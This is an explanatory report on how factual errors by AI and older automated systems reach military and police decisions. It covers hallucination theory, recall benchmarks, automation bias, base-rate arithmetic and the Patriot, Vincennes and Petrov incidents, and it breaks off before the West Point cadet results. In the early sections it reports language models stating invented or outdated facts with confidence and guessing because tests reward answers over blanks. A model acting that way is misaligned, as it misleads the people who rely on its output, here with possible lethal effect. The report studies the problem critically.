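# Security consequences of factual errors in AI systems used for high-stakes decisions

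## What counts as a factual error and how it reaches a decision

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort images, search databases, summarise documents and suggest targets. The output is usually a factual claim, such as that a vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher or that a man in a crowd is on a watch list. Some of these claims are false, and people who act on them may arrest the wrong man or fire at the wrong aircraft. Dismissing a true claim can do as much harm. How often either mistake happens depends on the software, who reads its output, how fast they read it, and how they can check it.

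A factual error is an output of an AI system that states or implies something false about the world, whatever the cause. Software produces a factual error when it accurately repeats a mistaken file, and also when it invents the file. The term does not cover bad advice based on true facts.

### Kinds of error

Fabrication is the kind of error that people usually call hallucination. A generative model, which composes new text or images, produces a detail that none of its inputs support. For example, an analyst asks for a summary of twelve intercepted messages, and the summary mentions a meeting in a town that appears in none of them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes output that contradicts the supplied material from output that conflicts with the training data or with reality. A careful analyst can catch a contradiction by rereading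 the twelve messages, but checking a claim about something outside them requires other sources, which may not exist.

Misclassification means assigning a real object or person to the wrong category. For example, image-recognition software might mark a water tanker in drone footage as a missile launcher. This kind of error can occur in systems that don't use a language model. Because the object exists, a reviewer may be able to identify it by checking the footage again.

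A stale-data error occurs when a system or database repeats information that was once true but no longer is, as when a police computer still lists a car as stolen a month after its owner got it back. Chatbots also make these errors. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were often accurate but sometimes presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber's Turkish news summary, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, reports that on 15 September the DeepSeek chatbot named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. It also reports that several chatbots quoted a weekly asylum-support payment of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.

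Some errors fit none of these labels. In the same test, Google's Gemini put the number of small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026 at 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from a running total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the running total included 1 August, so the answer was too high by that day's arrivals. Both source figures were accurate and current, so an analyst who checked only those figures would not have found the error.

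### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a language model until the probabilities it assigns to strings of words resemble those in a huge collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model would still generate falsehoods even if that collection contained no errors.

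Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors, and the job of sorting one from the other. Any language model can do this job after a fashion: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that had fitted the text well and hardly ever produced a falsehood would sort the pile well. So where good sorting is impossible, good generation must be impossible too. Kalai and colleagues express this as an inequality:

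error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (share of the pile wrongly sorted) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and E is the number of plausible errors. δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it tends to be small after pretraining.

Birthdays illustrate the inequality. A person's name or job doesn't reveal their birthday, so when the date is missing from the training text, a model can only sort true claims about it from false ones by chance. The share it sorts wrongly is then close to one half, and twice that is close to one. V/E is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The lower limit on the error rate for facts of this sort is therefore close to 100 percent. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

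*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a narrower version of the result. For arbitrary facts like these, a model whose probabilities fit its training text will produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear in the text exactly once. According to the newer paper, if a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of them wrong. The earlier paper also finds no statistical reason for falsehoods about facts that recur often, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. This is less reassuring for intelligence work, where questions are probably more often about rarely mentioned facts. A minor militia commander or a newly built depot may appear in public text once, or never.

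A model could still avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it would be a very poor fit to human language. Cossio relays a stronger claim from theoretical computer science, that every computable language model must hallucinate on some question. But the theorem counts any output other than the single correct answer as a hallucination, including an honest "I don't know". It also doesn't give a rate of hallucination, so it is little help in estimating how many of a week's summaries contain a made-up claim.

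Developers try to remove fabrications in later training, but they persist, partly because common tests give no credit for a blank answer, which rewards guessing. Another reason may lie in the models themselves. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration, where a model's confidence matches its overall rate of success, from discrimination, where its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to throw out.

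Yona and colleagues estimated the size of this tradeoff with a simulation. A model that starts with 25 percent of its answers wrong, and has a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, must discard 52 percent of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5 percent. If that ability is at the top of the range they found in published studies, the model must still discard about 28 percent. Developers who want a useful product are often unwilling to lose that many correct answers. Yona and colleagues offer the underlying limit as a conjecture. They use the word "hallucination" only for errors stated with confidence, and call a false claim with a suitable hedge a hypothesis. Under the definition used here, such a claim is still a factual error, though a much less dangerous one if the hedge reaches the person who decides.

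### How often it happens now

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a current test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The revision dropped questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so declining to answer doesn't change it.

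The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", a name that is easy to misread. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so it measures how the model behaves when it does not know the answer. In a copy of the results from November 2026, the lowest rates were 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

These figures can be used to estimate the share of all questions each model answered wrongly, which is closer to what a user would encounter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly, more than two thirds of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies about 59 percent right, 5 percent wrong and the rest partly answered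 or declined. Of these two models, the one with more right answers also gave more wrong ones. This is compatible with the trade-off that Yona and colleagues describe, though a comparison of two different models cannot show what either would lose by answering fewer questions.

The scores have risen quickly. When the test launched in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) still took the score of 54 as a sign that the best models are far from reliable at recall. That is a fair comment on how much they can recall. For a security user, however, a model that scores 54 with few errors and many refusals is a very different product from one that scores 54 with many right answers and a good many wrong ones, and the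 score alone does not distinguish them. The questions are also hard, none of the six fields is military, and recall differs from summarising documents that an analyst has supplied, all of which are reasons not to treat 5 or 22 percent as the error rate of an intelligence tool.

Even the best models sometimes get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test from November 2026 that repeats simple questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. The top twelve models answered 99.3 to 100 percent of the questions correctly at least once. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered just over 92 percent correctly every time, so it got about one question in thirteen wrong at least once. The chance that any given answer is wrong should be a good deal lower than that, but an analyst who asks only once can't tell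 whether another attempt would give a different answer.

### From output to action

A false output causes harm when someone acts on it. The usual path runs from input data to model output, then to an analyst, a report, a commander and an action. In the example of the invented meeting, the input is twelve intercepted messages that contain no errors, and the model's summary adds the meeting. A stale error would probably have entered earlier, in the input, as an old record that no one updated. The analyst is best placed to catch the invented meeting because the messages are still at hand, but checking every sentence against them takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

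If the analyst lets the sentence through, it goes into a report under the analyst's name and looks like everything else in it. Provenance, the record of where a claim came from and which people and tools have altered it, could still expose the error. Without that record, the commander reads of a meeting in a town and has no reason to suspect that a machine supplied the claim. A second report that draws on the same summary may look like confirmation. The commander then sends a patrol or a drone to the town.

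The software used early in this path is a decision-support system, which gives a person information or a recommendation to accept or reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, name the American Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets, and Ukrainian systems such as Delta, which gather sensor data from the battlefield. They report that an American corps using Maven needed twenty people for targeting work that had occupied a cell with more than two thousand support staff during the invasion of Iraq. This is an obvious gain in efficiency, but it also means that far fewer people handle an output before a strike, and each has less time to examine it.

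A human in the loop is a person who must approve a system's output before it takes effect. This standard reassurance gives the person authority to reject the output, but does not ensure that they have the time, evidence or inclination to do so. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude from cases in driving, aviation and air defence that having a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident or error. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement from the American professional body for human factors research, goes further, arguing that the presence of AI can itself weaken the judgement of the people who oversee it. The statement urges Congress to impose restrictions. Its evidence on this point is a 2021 National Academies report, which drew on decades of research into automation and predates the current generation of language models.

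### Following and rejecting advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. It also occurs with systems that don't use AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Those who trusted the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the accounts were wrong.

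The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as the Post Office did. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues use driver assistance as an example of omission errors. In a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Omission errors are harder to study in security because a system that gives no alert leaves no false output for an investigator to find.

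The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues (2026) cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct output from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. Calibrated trust avoids both failings because a person relies on a system only as much as its accuracy at the task justifies. This differs from the calibration discussed earlier, which was a property of the model's confidence. A person with calibrated trust might rely on the same software almost entirely to read number plates but hardly at all to judge whether a man is armed.

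For any single piece of advice there are four possible outcomes, which Kahn and colleagues label as follows:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (a commission error) | Correct rejection |

The labels suit experiments better than real life. Someone who always follows a system that is right 98 times in 100, and has no way to check it, will be wrong twice, though following it may have been sensible each time. By the definition above, those errors are bad luck, because the person relied on the system no more than its accuracy warranted. Kahn and colleagues dealt with this by counting only the rounds in which participants could verify the answer by eye. They also concede that a person who rejects good advice may be confident in their first answer rather than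 distrustful of the machine. Omission errors do not fit in the table because they begin when the system gives no advice.

### Two illustrations in numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the quantities interact, and describe no real system. The number of errors that people act on is the number of outputs, times the error rate, times the share of errors that people accept. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 2 percent of them are wrong, and people accept 18 percent of the wrong ones, which is about the rate that Kahn and colleagues estimated for the public in their experiment:

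1,000 × 0.02 × 0.18 = 3.6

So the system produces 20 errors, and users miss between three and four of them. With ten times as many outputs, they miss 36, even though neither the software nor the people have become any worse. The two percentages are linked. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a developer halves the error rate and users check less carefully as a result, the number of errors acted on falls by less than half.

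The second illustration concerns searches for something rare. Precision is the share of a system's positive identifications that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the target is. Take a population of 100,000 people of whom 1 percent, or 1,000, are true targets. A system finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

- correct flags: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- false flags: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950
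- precision: 900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15 percent

Roughly 85 of every 100 people flagged are the wrong people. Yet the system sorted 94,950 of the 100,000 correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. Nearly all of those correct results are people it rightly did not flag. The same system's precision would be 67 percent if 10 percent of the population were targets, and below 2 percent if only one person in a thousand were. To reach 90 percent precision at the original base rate, the maker would have to cut the rate of false flags from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

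Human review can leave many false identifications in place. Suppose reviewers approve all 900 correct flags and, as in the first illustration, 18 percent of the false ones. They would reject 82 percent of the false flags but still approve 891, so almost half of the approved names would belong to the wrong person.

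## Three air-defence and early-warning incidents, 1983 to 2003

Military personnel had to decide whether to trust computer data about aircraft and missiles long before weapons used machine learning. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of an American nuclear attack. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computers had the plane's correct altitude and transponder code. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two allied jets they mistook for enemy missiles.

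All three systems were rule-based and used no machine learning. Engineers wrote the criteria, such as a certain speed or flight path, or the lack of a reply to a coded signal, and the software applied them.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers sort the objects they track and show them to the crew as icons on a screen. The system also sends coded identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

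In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado just after it began its descent and killed both men on board.

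The RAF board named eight contributory factors, starting with the classification criteria. Programmers had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. A working reply on the encrypted channel would have prevented the shootdown. The battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes, and a transponder without power might not have answered that query either.

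The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting would probably also have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

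According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command instead blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The two accounts are compatible, since the dead transponder made the Tornado look hostile only because the criteria treated a missing signal as a sign of a missile.

Ten days later, on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air-defence headquarters, which also designated its path as a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries made the same mistake and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The published summary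 did not explain why the batteries made the mistake. Isolation can't fully explain the Patriot errors, since this time a headquarters was involved and made the same error. If both batteries and the headquarters were relying on similar software and the same flight path, their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent judgements would have been.

The US Army Research Laboratory said these two incidents made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, a rate it called unacceptable. That implies about eleven engagements, nine of them correct, or a precision of roughly 82 percent at the moment of firing. This is too low for the safety of friendly pilots flying within the system's range, even if it may look respectable for missile defence.

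The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance after the war. SpaceNews reports that the panel thought the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel's remark that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise".

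### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a Navy combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. The best record of the shootdown is the US Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare the computers' second-by-second data with what the crew remembered. They did not have access to Iran's evidence, including the aircraft's flight recorder.

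On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fighting. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Flight 655 took off from there for Dubai 27 minutes late.

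| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new track 47 nautical miles away, with the transponder code Mode III 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | About 6,000 feet and climbing, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet and climbing | The ship told its flagship that it would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away |
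| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet and climbing, 20 miles away | Captain Rogers held his fire while warnings continued |
| 06:53 | About 11,000 feet and climbing, 15 miles away | Crew members began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the aircraft |

All of the roughly 290 people on board died. Seven minutes had passed since the radar first detected the aircraft, and Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds.

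The belief that Flight 655 was an F-14 came from a signal that was probably real but belonged to another aircraft. The identification supervisor queried transponders with a separate device. When he selected the new track on his console, the device began querying the area around Bandar Abbas. The query zone had to be moved by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds, so the device kept querying that area after the airliner had flown on. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered with Mode II 1100, a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the reply to the ship. The supervisor attributed the code to Flight 655.

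According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the published timetable for the flight. The sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. Another officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

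The false reports of descent are harder to explain, because the consoles showed a steady climb. Fogarty drew on a suggestion from Navy medical staff that the man making the reports had become convinced he was watching an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the man might have called out the falling range and others might have heard it as altitude, or that he might have misread the range as the altitude. The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several men recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

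Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to the data. Rogers was watching the large display, which could not show altitude in real time, and most of his attention was on the gunboats.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. The same false details had already misled Crowe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he wrongly said in his first public account that the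 aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at over 500 miles an hour.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Recent writers on automation often say that the ship's computer identified the aircraft correctly. In a 2024 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft ascending from launch. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in a 2026 paper, citing the 2024 brief, and treat the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion.

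According to the Navy's investigation, Aegis had the right altitude and held the right transponder code, Mode III, throughout. Both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III, and American forces had seen Iranian military planes transmit it, which is why Fogarty called it the least reliable of the codes. The radar could not show an aircraft's size. Crowe wrote that no sensor gave a clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14, and that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The only identifications that the investigation describes came from the crew, who labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

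Some doubt remains, because Aegis could apply certain labels automatically and the Navy removed the section on the ship's combat-system settings from the published report. The Navy also had an interest in defending an expensive new system. But if Aegis had labelled the aircraft as civilian, Fogarty and Crowe could have defended the system most easily by saying so, and neither did. Fogarty's strongest statement in favour of Aegis was that Rogers might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of tactical information.

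The crew overlooked correct data that should have made them doubt the F-14 report, after one man had misread a different device. They did not overrule a computer that had identified the aircraft as an airliner. "Algorithm aversion" is a poor name for this, since nobody considered the computer's altitude reading and decided to distrust it. Better displays might have helped more than greater trust in Aegis.

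### How the Army and Navy trained their crews

The CSET brief compares Patriot with Aegis because the two systems work in much the same way. In both, the crew can classify each track by hand or let the software do it. The software can recommend targets for the crew to engage, or fire by itself unless someone stops it.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics complained that training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust in the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent twelve years training Patriot's tactical control officers mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they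 needed to keep track of everything else in the air had declined.

The Navy tended to favour human judgement over automation. Several qualified sailors help identify an Aegis track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might malfunction and made clear that the responsibility was theirs.

This contrast is real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the Vincennes rather than the training its crew received. It also includes a rule that sailors who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply should assume the contact is an enemy, so a Navy crew following it could have shot down the Tornado too. A handful of accidents cannot show which approach is safer, because the two services faced different threats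 and nobody has counted the errors each approach prevented.

Whether a system is set to automatic or semi-automatic mode matters less than it seems to. Kahn and colleagues point out that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. They quote a researcher who considers such a system effectively fully automatic when its operators are poorly trained.

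### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

The evidence about Petrov is weaker because Moscow has published no comparable inquiry. Most of the story comes from interviews he gave years later.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. A missile from the United States would take roughly half an hour to arrive, and Petrov's superiors needed most of that time to decide on a response, so he had only minutes to report. He told them it was a false alarm. Ground radar later showed no missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, which would make the warning a misclassification.

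Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and no other source confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had not been sure. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so popular versions that sometimes credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war may overstate his role.

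Petrov's doubts also make sense given base rates. If a warning system produced one false alarm a year and a real attack came once a century (both figures are invented), only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, whatever confidence level the system reported. The Patriot crews were in a different position, because Iraq was firing missiles and most of their targets were real. Similar distrust by the crews might have led to deaths in Kuwait.

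### Where the incidents fit

The two-by-two table of right and wrong advice, followed or rejected, holds Petrov easily and the other two with some strain.

| Incident | What the system showed | What people did | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | False: an enemy missile | Fired | Automation bias (commission error) |
| Vincennes, altitude | True: climbing | Reported a descent and fired | Algorithm aversion, though they misread the data rather than distrusting it |
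| Vincennes, military code | Probably a real signal from another aircraft | Attached it to the airliner | Close to a commission error, but the mistaken link was human |
| Petrov, 1983 | False: five missiles | Reported a false alarm | Correct rejection |

Patriot's successful shots belong in the table's remaining cell, correct use. Even the Tornado case is harder to classify than the table suggests. The crew had one minute, no reply to their query and no wider air picture. Given the evidence they had, it's hard to say that they trusted the symbol too much. The excessive trust was more the Army's, which had taught its crews to fire early and had sent this one to war before its communications equipment arrived.

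### What carries over to present AI

These cases can't be used to estimate how often a modern image classifier or language model is wrong. They also don't show how people respond to fluent text, since the Patriot crew saw a symbol and Petrov saw a launch warning. The sample is biased as well, because people remember these incidents for the deaths that two caused and one might have caused, while the thousands of alerts that crews handled correctly left little record.

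The causes were also easier to find than they would be today. The RAF board could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network would rely on a very large number of learned weights instead of listed criteria, so if it mistook a Tornado for a missile, investigators might have to infer the cause by testing the network on other images.

A crew with a minute to decide and no second source of information has the same problem whether an engineer wrote the classification rule or a computer learned it from examples. A wrong label can also spread the same way in both cases. On the Vincennes, the label "F-14" began as one man's reading of one device. Within about a minute it was on the large display and in a report to the flagship, where nobody could verify it in time.

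### Whether a human in the loop prevents such accidents

People took part in the decision in all three cases, but only Petrov stopped an error, so having a human in the loop does not always prevent such accidents. A better way to judge a person's effect is to ask what would have happened without them. Patriot in automatic mode would probably have fired on the Tornado anyway, so the crew's approval made no difference. An automatic relay would have sent the Soviet warning up the chain of command as a real attack, so Petrov helped. On the Vincennes, the crew's reports made things worse if Fogarty was right about the combat system's data.

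Adding more people did not help much either. The false F-14 report passed from the identification supervisor to the captain's adviser, the captain, and finally the admiral on the flagship, who agreed that the ship could engage after a warning. Each relied on the person before him, so their agreement added no new evidence.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and some of them took it for a regular airliner. Their captain judged that it was no threat, citing among other reasons the lack of any fighter radar signal and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. People could therefore reach the right answer with the information available that morning. His calmer judgement does not prove that his crew was better, however, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats at the time.

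Waiting longer would not always have been safer. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and Fogarty listed that attack among the reasons why Rogers fired. Fogarty mostly wanted to change the information in front of the crew. He recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large display and making the query device follow the aircraft that the operator had selected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by radio query after take-off, when a fault like the Tornado's could still have been found.

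## Aircraft identification experiments with the public and West Point cadets

An inquiry into a shootdown can reconstruct one decision, but it can't show how often other people would have decided the same way. To measure that, researchers must give many people the same choice and know the right answer each time. In a 2022 survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice that was often wrong. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and education.

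The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The researchers think military education may be the reason, which would be good news for armed forces buying such tools. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the fairly good evidence for the difference itself.

### One trial, step by step

Participants first learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then complete five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback.

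Participants then complete ten rounds that count, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft is friendly or hostile. In the first five rounds, the visible features are enough to tell. The last five are harder, and when one feature is completely hidden, even a careful participant can't be sure.

Next, the participant reads advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice is only an identification, "friendly" or "enemy", with a sentence about the adviser. In some rounds the adviser has "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and in others it is still in testing. The participant then sees their first answer again and gives a final one. For example, someone who identified an aircraft as friendly might read that a well-tested algorithm classified it as an enemy, and then keep or change their answer. The researchers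 call a change of answer a switch. In about one round in nine there is no advice, and the first answer stands.

The experiments used no AI system. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice would be right and whether to attribute it to an algorithm or an analyst. The "well-tested" algorithm was therefore right about half the time, and so was the one still in testing. A participant with perfectly calibrated trust would have ignored all the advice. But no participant could have known at the start how unreliable it was, so it was sensible to believe the description and switch answers.

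The experiments measure how readily people defer to an unfamiliar adviser with stated credentials. An analyst who has used the same tool for six months can judge it by its past performance. That tool is probably right far more than half the time, which might make the analyst less watchful.

### How reliance varied with knowledge of AI

The 2022 survey covered about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China, it included only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to follow the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between.

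To test this, they scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined two quiz questions about the technology, how much the person had heard or read about it, and whether the person had programmed or had used applications such as translation software and recognised them as AI. They then estimated the chance of a switch after AI advice, holding other characteristics at their averages:

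| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four measures rise and then fall, as the theory predicted. The fall is less secure than the rise, because few people scored near the top. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve for overall background comes from an equation of this form, where x is the score and p is the chance of switching:

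log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

For small x, the positive term dominates and p rises. The squared term eventually grows faster, so p peaks at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and then falls. The 16 percent figure comes from setting x = 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where the equation gives roughly 19 percent. Within the sample, then, people with the most AI background switched about as often as those with the least.

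The curve also counts every switch after AI advice, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures how much people relied on the advice. The peak amounts to over-reliance only if the extra switches were bad ones. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence on this from people who had scored below 60 percent in practice and then switched because AI advice contradicted them. Among those with little background in AI, about half of these switches were corrections, which is what blind acceptance of random advice would produce. The share rose to nearly 70 percent among those with the most background, who seem to have been better at judging when to accept the advice.

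People also switched their answers more often when they read that the adviser was well tested. They deferred most to the human analyst when advisers were well tested, but preferred the algorithm when advisers were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an algorithm still in testing to do better than an analyst still in testing. Participants with little general trust in AI paid less attention to whether the algorithm had completed testing, which suggests that a good test record will do little to win over people who already distrust AI.

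### What the cadets did

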